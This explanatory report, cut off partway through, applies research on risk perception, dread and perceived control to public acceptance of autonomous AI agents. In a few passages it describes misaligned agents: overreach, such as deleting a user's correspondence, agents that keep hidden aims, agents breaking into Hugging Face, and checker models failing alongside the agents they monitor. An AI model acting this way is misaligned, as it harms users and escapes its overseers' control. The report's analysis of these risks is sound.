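# Public Dread, Perceived Control and the Acceptance of Autonomous AI Agents

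## How perceived risk is measured, and what makes an AI system an agent

Risk perception research studies how people judge the dangers of technologies and activities. The field developed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when nuclear power and other technologies met public opposition that puzzled industrialists and regulators. Specialists usually equated a technology's risk with its expected harm, meaning the deaths or injuries it was likely to cause in a year. The public also cared about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, whether they had chosen to be exposed to it, whether anyone understood it, and whether they could control it.

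An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money, and that chooses some of the steps itself. Its users hand over part of a task to it, but people who never chose to use it may still receive its emails or share a road with it. The older research on perceived risk offers a way to find out what alarms or reassures people about such systems, which is separate from how dangerous the systems are.

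### From accident records to questionnaires

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer the public's tolerance for risk from accident statistics, using a method called revealed preferences. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, the number of deaths Americans tolerated from driving, flying or electric power would indicate how much risk they found acceptable for a given benefit.

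Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quoted and then tested three tentative conclusions that Starr had drawn. The first was that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it as when they do not. The second was that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. The third was that people seem to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

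Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's own data and got different numbers. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary line rested on only three usable points, because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth (natural hazards) and had placed it on the chart arbitrarily. With such different slopes, the two lines cross, and the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk changes roughly twentyfold with each doubling of the benefit, so no single figure such as 1,000 can describe it. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen objected to Starr's calculations, but they still thought that choice and personal control played an important part in what people accept.

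Accident records also measure only the actual level of risk, but people act on what they believe the level to be. Better accident data would still not have shown what they believed.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues had 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judge thirty activities and technologies by questionnaire. In this method, which became known as the psychometric approach, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers find which ratings correlate. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that such research has practical value because regulators who do not understand how the public thinks about risk may write well-intended policies that fail.

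### The method, step by step

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 US adults recruited online in 2013. They kept the thirty hazards and nearly all of the wording, so their account shows how the procedure works.

The researchers start with a list of hazards, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. One group of participants ranks them by the risk of dying, gives the least risky a score of 10, and scores the others in proportion, so that a hazard twice as risky gets 20. Another group does the same for benefits. Both groups then judge whether the present risk of each hazard is acceptable, too high, or lower than it needs to be, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level. Motor vehicles, for instance, had a perceived risk of 50, and the participants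 who scored risk wanted them nearly eight times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.

Participants also rate every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. These are the nine scales, with the average ratings from 2013 for three of the hazards:

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food preservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
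| Immediacy | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
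| Dread | people think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Each figure is an average over all participants, and the rest of the analysis uses only these averages. Many of the scales overlap. Across the thirty hazards, the two knowledge scales had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 that they were unrelated. Involuntariness and controllability had a correlation of −0.80, so people tended to rate the more involuntary risks as less controllable.

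Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with a smaller number of factors. The analyst first standardises each scale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first factor is the weighted sum of the nine scales that varies most from hazard to hazard, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. Each standardised scale has a variance of 1, so a factor's share of the total variance is the sum of its nine squared loadings divided by nine. In 2013 the sum was 4.23 for the first factor, or 47 per cent of the total, and 3.31 for the second, or 37 per cent. A third factor would have added only 6 per cent. Two numbers per hazard therefore keep 84 per cent of the variation in the nine averages.

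Researchers name each factor based on the scales that load on it. In the version that became standard in the 1980s, dread risk combines lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines unobservable effects, delayed effects, novelty, and poor understanding by both science and the people exposed.

Each hazard can be plotted by its two scores, with dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* placed nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology high on both. Coal mining, large dams and commercial aviation were dreaded but familiar. Microwave ovens and water chlorination were poorly understood but aroused little dread, and bicycles and power mowers were low on both. Dread risk mattered more for policy because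 the higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier lay people judged the hazard and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same three researchers, found that nuclear power was the extreme case. It scored at or near the worst end on every quality measured, and most lay groups ranked its risk far higher than experts did. Positions on the map can change, however. By 2013 nuclear power was still high on dread but had fallen to tenth of the thirty hazards on unknown risk.

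### An example with invented ratings

Suppose a group of people rates three systems: a chatbot that answers questions, an email agent that reads a person's inbox and sends replies, and a self-driving car. The numbers below are invented, and 7 is always the more alarming end of the scale.

| Invented average rating | Chatbot | Email agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | 2 | 3 | 5 |
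| Likely to be fatal if it fails | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| New | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Poorly understood by the people exposed | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Beyond the person's control | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Three hazards are too few for a factor analysis, so this report uses the average of the first two rows as the score for dread risk and the average of the next two as the score for unknown risk. The chatbot scores 1.5 on dread and 4 on unknown, the email agent 2.5 and 6, and the car 5.5 and 4.5. The email agent falls in the same region as the microwave oven in the early studies, poorly understood but not much feared. The car is high on dread.

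Neither score includes the control rating in the last row. If the analyst averaged it with the two dread ratings, the email agent's dread score would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. A reader might then conclude that the agent frightened people, when people had reported only that they could not control it.

The example also shows that averaging can hide differences between people. Suppose the ratings came from just two people, Ana and Ben, who also rated the overall risk of each system. For the chatbot, the email agent and the car, in that order, Ana rates dread at 1, 2 and 4 and risk at 3, 4 and 7. Ben rates dread at 3, 4 and 6 and risk at 1, 2 and 5. The averages rise together, from 2 to 3 to 5 for dread and from 2 to 3 to 6 for risk. Yet Ben dreads every system more than Ana does and rates every system as less risky.

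Real data show a milder form of the same problem. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings of 95 lay people. Across thirty hazards, average dread and average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68. When they compared individuals' ratings within each hazard, the correlation averaged 0.19, with 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles.

Part of that drop comes from the measurement. Averaging smooths out careless answers and differences in how readily people choose extreme ratings, but comparisons between individuals keep both. When nearly everyone agrees that a technology is dreadful, their ratings also vary too little to correlate with much else. A separate survey of 367 people, which deliberately included both Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, found many of the familiar relationships within nuclear power alone. Still, the map describes how a group sees hazards on average.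 It is a weak basis for predicting what one person thinks of one technology, and researchers dispute how much of public attitudes it explains even at the group level.

### Why control needs its own measure

Two studies linked perceived control to different factors. The 1978 questionnaire asked how far a person could "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury" from each hazard. In that study, control loaded mainly on the unknown factor (−0.83, compared with −0.24 on dread). When Fox-Glassman and Weber asked the same question, control loaded mainly on dread (−0.88, compared with −0.34 on unknown). They warn that both samples were too small for an exact comparison of the two analyses. Their participants also agreed less about control than about any of the other eight qualities.

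Researchers at SUNY Buffalo ran a more direct test in *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), using surveys of the US public about four risks: the COVID-19 pandemic, COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and mpox vaccines. For all four risks, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences loaded on the dread factor, while lack of knowledge among the public and among scientists loaded on the unknown factor. For two of them, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

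Each of these analyses covered a single risk, so its correlations were across respondents, while the older maps used correlations across hazards. That change, rather than anything special about diseases, may explain some of the difference. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a survey respondent who feels unable to control something also dreads it. The distinction between control and dread matters for AI agents because developers can change how much control a user has without changing what the agent can do.

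### Agents, autonomy and misalignment

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agents broadly, as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. This report uses a slightly narrower definition, which also requires the system to choose some of its own steps. A chatbot that only returns text is not an agent under this definition, but the same AI model is one when it has access to a mail account and decides which messages to answer. A simple program that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" also acts on the world, but it is not an agent because it doesn't choose any of its steps.

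An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developer has designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy differs from capability, which is how well the agent performs tasks, and from the range of tools the agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy, although it can do very little. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

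*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The email agent could work at any of them with the same underlying model. An operator writes the replies and asks the agent for a phrase or a summary. A collaborator divides the inbox with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant gives the agent preferences and comments while it plans and drafts. An approver allows or refuses the messages the agent proposes to send, and an observer watches it send them.

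Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. If a user asks the email agent to tidy an inbox and it does so by deleting ten years of correspondence, this is a form of misalignment called overreach, in which the agent goes beyond its task. The term also covers a system that keeps a hidden aim of its own across many tasks, which is much more serious and harder for a user to notice. If a fraudster tells an agent to send fraudulent emails and it does, this is misuse rather than misalignment.

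### Two kinds of control, two kinds of acceptance

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can prevent, stop or undo what a technology does, whether or not they can. Actual control is the measured share of unwanted actions that they do prevent, stop or undo. Suppose the email agent attempts 100 messages that its user would not want sent. The user refuses 60 of them and recalls another 10 in time, so actual control is 70 per cent. If the user believes that they stop or recall almost all such messages, perceived control is well above actual control.

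Perceived and actual control can also differ because someone else holds the control. The participants in 2013 rated the controllability of commercial aviation at only 2.7 out of 7 on average. A passenger can do very little to prevent a crash, but pilots and air traffic controllers can do a great deal. Similarly, an agent's developer may block harmful actions that the user never sees, which raises actual control without necessarily making the user feel more in charge.

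Acceptance also has two senses. A person may be willing to use a technology, or willing to let others deploy it where it affects them. Someone might happily ride in a self-driving car but object to driverless lorries outside a school. Someone else might refuse to let an agent write their email but not mind receiving messages from other people's agents. The two senses follow Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk, and sales figures are evidence only of willingness to use.

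The psychometric questionnaires come closer to the second sense. Participants were told that an unacceptably high risk calls for serious action, such as legislation to restrict the activity. Even so, people may accept a hazard they consider very risky. In 1978, participants wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between perceived risk and desired reduction. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest of all thirty hazards but, on average, judged the current level of risk from them to be about acceptable.

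## The view that public dread contains information experts leave out

Paul Slovic and his colleagues argued that lay people and experts often disagree about a technology because they mean different things by "risk". Experts usually mean expected harm, while the lay meaning also covers catastrophe, consent, fairness and harm to future generations. On this view, public dread is partly a response to real features of a technology that a yearly death toll leaves out.

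Slovic called the two outlooks "rival rationalities" and wrote that each side must "respect the insights and intelligence of the other". In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) drew from Slovic's papers a list of seven qualities that make a risk less acceptable even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Five of them come from the 1978 questionnaire.

Consent and fairness are the easiest of these to defend. Suppose two factories each cause one death a year on average. In the first, the person who dies is a worker who knew the danger and earned extra pay for it. In the second, it is a neighbour who breathed the fumes and received nothing. The death tolls are equal, but the case for requiring the second factory to change is stronger.

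### Nuclear power, first or twentieth

For *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had three lay groups and a group of experts rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. The groups disagreed most about nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked it first, members of the Active Club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' average judgments followed recorded or calculated deaths so closely that the researchers concluded that experts treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay judgments followed the death counts only moderately.

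To check whether lay people believed that nuclear power killed a great many people each year, the researchers asked them to estimate deaths in an average year, and then to give a multiplier for a disastrous year. The estimates for an average year were low, but the multipliers were high. Someone who estimated 20 deaths and gave a multiplier of 500, for instance, expected 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. Almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25 per cent implied at least 100,000.

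Technical analysts had reached very different figures from the lay estimates. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in any year with 100 reactors running. Such an accident therefore adds less than 0.002 prompt deaths a year to the expected harm. The comparison with the lay estimates is inexact, because "prompt" excludes deaths from cancers that appear years later, which some respondents may have had in mind.

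Slovic's group took the disaster estimates as evidence that lay people were judging something other than expected deaths. But lay people may have read an "average year" as a typical year. A person who expects 20 deaths a year in 49 years out of 50 and 100,000 in the fiftieth could then answer 20, while expecting about 2,000 deaths a year overall. That person may be counting expected harm as an expert does, but with different beliefs about how likely and how large a disaster is. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported in *Facts vs. Fears* that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious reactor accident was likely in their lifetime and could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions.

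Part of the disagreement was therefore about facts, and one side could be wrong about them. But better accident estimates would not settle how much consent, fairness and the interests of future generations should count.

### How experts can miss a disaster

The experts' figures also rested on judgment. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces each kind of failure back to its possible causes. The estimate doesn't include the risk from any cause they leave out of the tree.

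Slovic and colleagues described an experiment that tested whether people notice such gaps. Participants estimated what share of cars' failures to start was due to each cause. Some saw a list of six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a category for all other problems. Others saw the list without three of the named causes, so they should have moved those failures into "other". Based on the answers of people who saw the full list, "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it reached only 14 per cent. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better, but they still put only 21.5 per cent in "other" when it should have been 44.1 per cent.

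Engineers can also list every cause correctly and still miss a connection between them. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent backups. If five backups each independently fail one time in 100, all five will fail together one time in 10 billion. But if the chance of a fire that disables all five is one in 10,000, the real risk is a million times the calculated risk.

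John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quoted, argued that no one could support accident probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year. Reactors are so complex, he wrote, that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes such tiny numbers meaningless. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

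A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. Experts therefore had less reason to treat their own figure as the real risk and everyone else's as a misperception, although wider margins do not make the public's figure of 100,000 deaths correct.

Experts also disagree about what risk means. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, noted that some experts mean the worst possible outcome, others the average loss, and others a weighting of all possible outcomes. Their judgments also vary with their field and employer. Life scientists rated nuclear power and radioactive waste as riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists rated them as riskier than business consultants did.

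### Three Mile Island and signal value

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, but reports no detectable health effects from the small release of radioactivity. An NRC estimate quoted in *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* put the average extra dose for the 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. Some later studies found raised cancer rates in the area and others did not, and it is hard to establish whether the accident caused any cancers.

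The accident was still very costly. The cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The accident also devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and more public opposition to reactors in general. In 1980, the electricity industry's research journal put the cost of the public reaction as high as $500 billion.

Slovic and his colleagues explained such reactions by an accident's signal value, the extent to which people take the accident as evidence of worse to come, regardless of the harm it did. A train crash may kill many people without causing much public alarm, because railways are familiar and people already know that trains sometimes crash. But a small reactor accident can suggest that the operators do not understand or control the technology.

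This response can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two theories about a new kind of reactor. Under the first, a serious accident happens once in 20,000 reactor-years, and under the second, once in 500. An observer gives the first theory a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent. An accident then happens within the first 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one accident in that time was about 2.5 per cent under the first theory and 63 per cent under the second. By Bayes' rule, the observer should now give the second theory a 74 per cent chance, even if the accident hurt nobody. Another train crash would barely change estimates of the risk of rail travel, because the long record of railways already shows roughly how often trains crash.

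Three Mile Island did reveal the kind of information experts can leave out. The operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems because of poor training and a badly designed control room, and the NRC afterwards changed operator training and emergency planning. But Slovic and colleagues observed that some people saw the accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others saw it as proof that the containment worked.

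McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared small surveys from just before and just after the 1986 disaster. Dread of nuclear power rose, but participants also rated its risks as better known and less severe than before.

### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues tried to explain how a minor accident can have large effects. They took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it means either strengthening or weakening a signal.

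The process begins with an event, such as an accident or a report of pollution, and then has two main stages. In the first, information about the event passes through what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations: scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. At each station, people select some of the information, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a changed message. The researchers identified four features of the information that can increase alarm: its volume, disagreement over the facts, dramatic presentation, and words or images with strong associations. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.

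Scientists can change the information about a risk before anyone else sees it. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) focused its assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide on those two sources. The EPA knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air, but the public heard only about the cancer risk from food and water.

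In the second stage, people interpret and respond to what they have heard, using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from their social and political groups. They also judge the event's signal value and may come to avoid a place or product because of its reputation. Their responses have further effects, such as lower sales, new regulations, lawsuits or a loss of trust, and other people react to those. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, then fell by more than 25 per cent.

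The same process can make people too calm. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious risks that aroused little public interest. They also warned that alarm can raise the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, even though starting and stopping are the riskiest phases of operation.

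Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether a later theory could predict which risks people would amplify. The framework is more useful for tracing a reaction after it has happened. They also thought that analysts should count the wider costs of public reaction as part of the risk, and saw that reaction as a correction to narrow technical estimates. These costs are real, but counting them this way means that fear of something can be enough to make it count as risky. If alarm over a harmless error led hospitals to abandon a useful AI agent, patients would be worse off, but that would not show that the error had been dangerous.

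### The case for taking dread of AI agents seriously

Many people are exposed to AI agents without choosing to be. For example, someone else's agent may read an inbox that contains their private messages. They may also depend on a bank's or employer's agent without knowing it exists. The user or company saves time or money, but some of the agent's errors affect other people. A developer that measures only how well the agent serves its users will miss those errors.

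Agents also raise the problem of common-mode failure. Many of them run on copies of one AI model, so a situation that leads one copy to take a misaligned action may lead the others to do the same. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a copy of one agent to manage prescriptions, and each copy fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten clinics have trouble on a typical day, and the others can help them. If the failures share a cause, all the copies fail on the same day and work on the other 99. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second no clinic can help another, so patients are likely to suffer more. Agents can also influence one another, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

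Safeguards can fail together too. Some developers have a second model check each action an agent proposes. If the second model is a copy of the agent's model, it may miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it, much as the five cooling systems at Browns Ferry shared one weak point. Using different models, or updating the copies at different times, would make them less likely to fail together. Human workers also make shared mistakes, for instance when they all follow one faulty guideline, but they vary more than identical copies of a model.

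The last argument for this view is that agents' record is too short to show the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one developer's agents cause $5 million a year in small losses, from deleted files and mistaken purchases, and also have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Their expected harm is $105 million a year. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, in which case the records will show losses of only $5 million a year.

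### How little a clean record rules out

A standard calculation shows how high the risk of a disaster could plausibly be despite an accident-free record. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in any one year, and assume that *p* is constant and the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, and any higher value would make such a record less likely still. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

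| Years without a disaster | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Two years without a disaster cannot, on their own, rule out a chance as high as 78 per cent, but they do not show that the chance is that high. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

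A disaster-free record can leave room for many future disasters, even when a developer's agents have completed far more tasks than any reactor has run years. If the agents have completed 10 million independent tasks without a disaster, the bound is about 3 in 10 million per task, which still allows for about 300 disasters if they perform a billion tasks the next year. The tasks may not be independent either. If the danger comes from a faulty update that would affect every copy at once, 10 million tasks under the old version are hardly a test of it.

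A clean record is weak evidence of safety, but that alone is not a reason for dread, because the same table applies to a new brand of toaster. Nobody fears a toaster catastrophe, since nobody can describe how one would happen. For agents, shared models and access to tools suggest ways a large failure could happen. Estimating its likelihood requires other evidence, such as deliberate tests and records of near misses.

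### Whether people dread the right things by the right amount

The good reasons analysts give for dreading a technology may not be the public's reasons. For example, many people may not know that different companies' agents run on the same model, so their dread may not reflect the danger of shared failures.

Sunstein questioned the original surveys because participants did not bring up qualities such as voluntariness or fairness themselves. The researchers supplied the qualities and asked for ratings. People who already believed that a technology killed many people might then have rated it badly on every quality. In a ranking of ninety hazards, smoking came ninth and marijuana eighty-fifth. Sunstein could not see how the listed qualities would explain that gap, and suggested that people thought smoking did much more harm.

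Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, made a similar argument about consent. People tend to regard driving as a voluntary risk, although most have to travel by car and nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver. Perhaps they call a risk involuntary because it already worries them. Margolis also found it strange that a list of nineteen qualities from this research omitted expected harm, since danger is the first thing people mention when asked why they are worried.

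*Rating the Risks* did not ignore deaths, however. It could predict the risk judgments of the League members and students almost perfectly from ratings of dread, ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. This is good evidence that lay people consider the number of deaths, but weaker evidence that dread causes them to judge a risk as high, because dread ratings and risk judgments may largely measure the same alarm.

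Even if people dread a technology for relevant reasons, they may dread it far too much or too little. An average dread rating of 6 instead of 3 on a 7-point scale does not show whether a society should spend twice as much or a hundred times as much to prevent each death, because the scale's units cannot be converted into money or lives. Dread may also be a poor guide to probability. Sunstein (2002) cited psychological experiments in which, once a possible outcome aroused strong emotions, differences in its probability had relatively little effect. Someone who reacts that way might dread a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster about as much as a 1 in a million chance, although the first carries a thousand times the expected harm. Similarly, nuclear power's low number of deaths per unit of electricity is compatible with either a small or a substantial chance of catastrophe, and the strength of public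 dread does not help determine which is correct.

Governments can account for consent and control without relying on the strength of public feeling. Sunstein noted that when the EPA analysed a limit on arsenic, it tested the effect of raising the monetary value of the risk by 7 per cent because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable. Starr's ratio of 1,000, which Otway and Cohen disputed, would give involuntary risks far more weight than that, and surveys of dread cannot show which figure is closer to right.

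## The view that dread leads to worse decisions than counting harms

Sunstein and other critics argue that strong feelings such as dread make decisions about risk worse, because they draw money and attention to vivid dangers and away from larger ones that nobody fears. They want governments to estimate how many people each option would kill or injure, weigh that against the benefits, and resist public pressure to do otherwise. Sunstein wrote that sensible policies "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

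Stephen Breyer, a US judge who later joined the Supreme Court, illustrated the problem in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) with a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. One company fought in court over the $9.3 million cost of a final stage of cleaning. That stage would increase the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer thought that regulators often spent this much to remove the last tenth of a risk while cheaper ways to save lives went unfunded. One case cannot show how often that happens, so the argument needs evidence about how people judge risks and the consequences of those judgments.

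### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) collected evidence that when a danger becomes ten times as likely, people often worry only slightly more, especially if the outcome arouses strong emotion. If they judged risks by expected harm, their worry would increase about tenfold.

In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of something unpleasant. The median offer to avoid a $20 penalty rose from $1 at the lower chance to $18 at the higher, roughly in line with the expected loss. The median offer to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock rose only from $7 to $10.

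Sunstein tried the same idea on a question that regulators actually face. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two probabilities, and either a plain description of the cancer or a gruesome one. Their average offers were:

| Cancer risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
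| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173 per cent with the plain description and by 81 per cent with the gruesome one. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that emotion made the students less sensitive to probability. With either description, though, their offers rose far less than tenfold.

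People can neglect probability even when they feel little emotion. In a study of insurance, participants offered the same amount on average whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each saw only one of these risks, and many may have had no sense of its size. Neglecting probability can also make people too calm. When researchers described the chance of dying in a car accident as 0.00000025 per trip, 90 per cent of participants said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 per cent.

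Sunstein used this research against Slovic's idea of rival rationalities. He agreed that lay people care about things that death tolls omit, such as whether a risk falls unfairly on the poor, but he thought that probability neglect explained much of their disagreement with experts. Studies comparing radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a radioactive gas, help separate the two explanations. At the same stated probability, participants found nuclear waste much more threatening. Their values could explain that, since companies produce nuclear waste, while radon occurs naturally. But participants also reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in a million risk, and it is hard to think of a value that would justify ignoring a tenfold difference in the chance of harm.

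Most of these experiments used hypothetical payments. Sunstein expected people to attend more to probability when they bore the burden of a precaution themselves, as frequent flyers do when they queue for airport security. Voters who demand a regulation usually see little of the burden it creates.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how one person's mistake about a risk can spread through a whole society. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sales of earthquake insurance, for instance, rise after an earthquake and fall as memories fade. In an availability cascade, each person who expresses alarm brings the danger to mind for others, who then express alarm too.

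Part of the process is informational, because people who know little about a danger reasonably learn from what others seem to believe. Suppose 100 people each investigate whether a new AI agent is dangerous, each with a two in three chance of being right, and announce their conclusions in turn. The agent is safe, but the first two people both get the wrong answer, which has a 1 in 9 chance of happening, and announce that it is dangerous. The third person finds evidence that it is safe, but two results outweigh one, so the third person also calls it dangerous. Everyone afterwards has the same reason to do so. All 100 people now agree because of two mistaken investigations, although none of them has reasoned badly.

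The other part is reputational, in that some people who privately doubt that the agent is dangerous will keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades to support their own agendas. Environmental groups publicised Three Mile Island to win tighter regulation, and companies publicised enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

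Kuran and Sunstein recognised that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. They wanted to protect governments from the harmful ones by insulating civil servants from sudden public demands, requiring cost-benefit analysis and peer review, and giving the public a scientific database of risks. But harmful and useful cascades look alike while they are happening. Kuran and Sunstein could call their main examples costly errors because they had already concluded that the dangers were minor, and that conclusion requires separate evidence about the harm.

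### Deaths per unit of electricity

There is a great deal of such evidence about nuclear power. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), because comparing total deaths would tend to make the most widely used source look the most dangerous.

Our World in Data takes its death rates for fossil fuels from a 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, and most of the deaths are from air pollution. Averaging the study's figures for different types of coal gives about 29 deaths per TWh (range 7 to 114), while gas causes about 3 (range 0.7 to 11). Our World in Data's own estimate for nuclear power, which includes the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, is about 0.03, and its rates for wind and solar power are similarly low.

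The death rates rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers model coal deaths from estimates of how much pollution people breathe, but for wind and solar power they count deaths in accidents. Their estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between nuclear power and fossil fuels. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 TWh, so nuclear power would have had to kill about 280,000 people to match the rate for gas, and nearly 3 million to match coal. The record so far does not rule out a rare accident much worse than Chernobyl, but deaths from coal happen every year.

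### The cost of closing reactors in Germany and Japan

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 people protested against nuclear power across Germany. The government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017.

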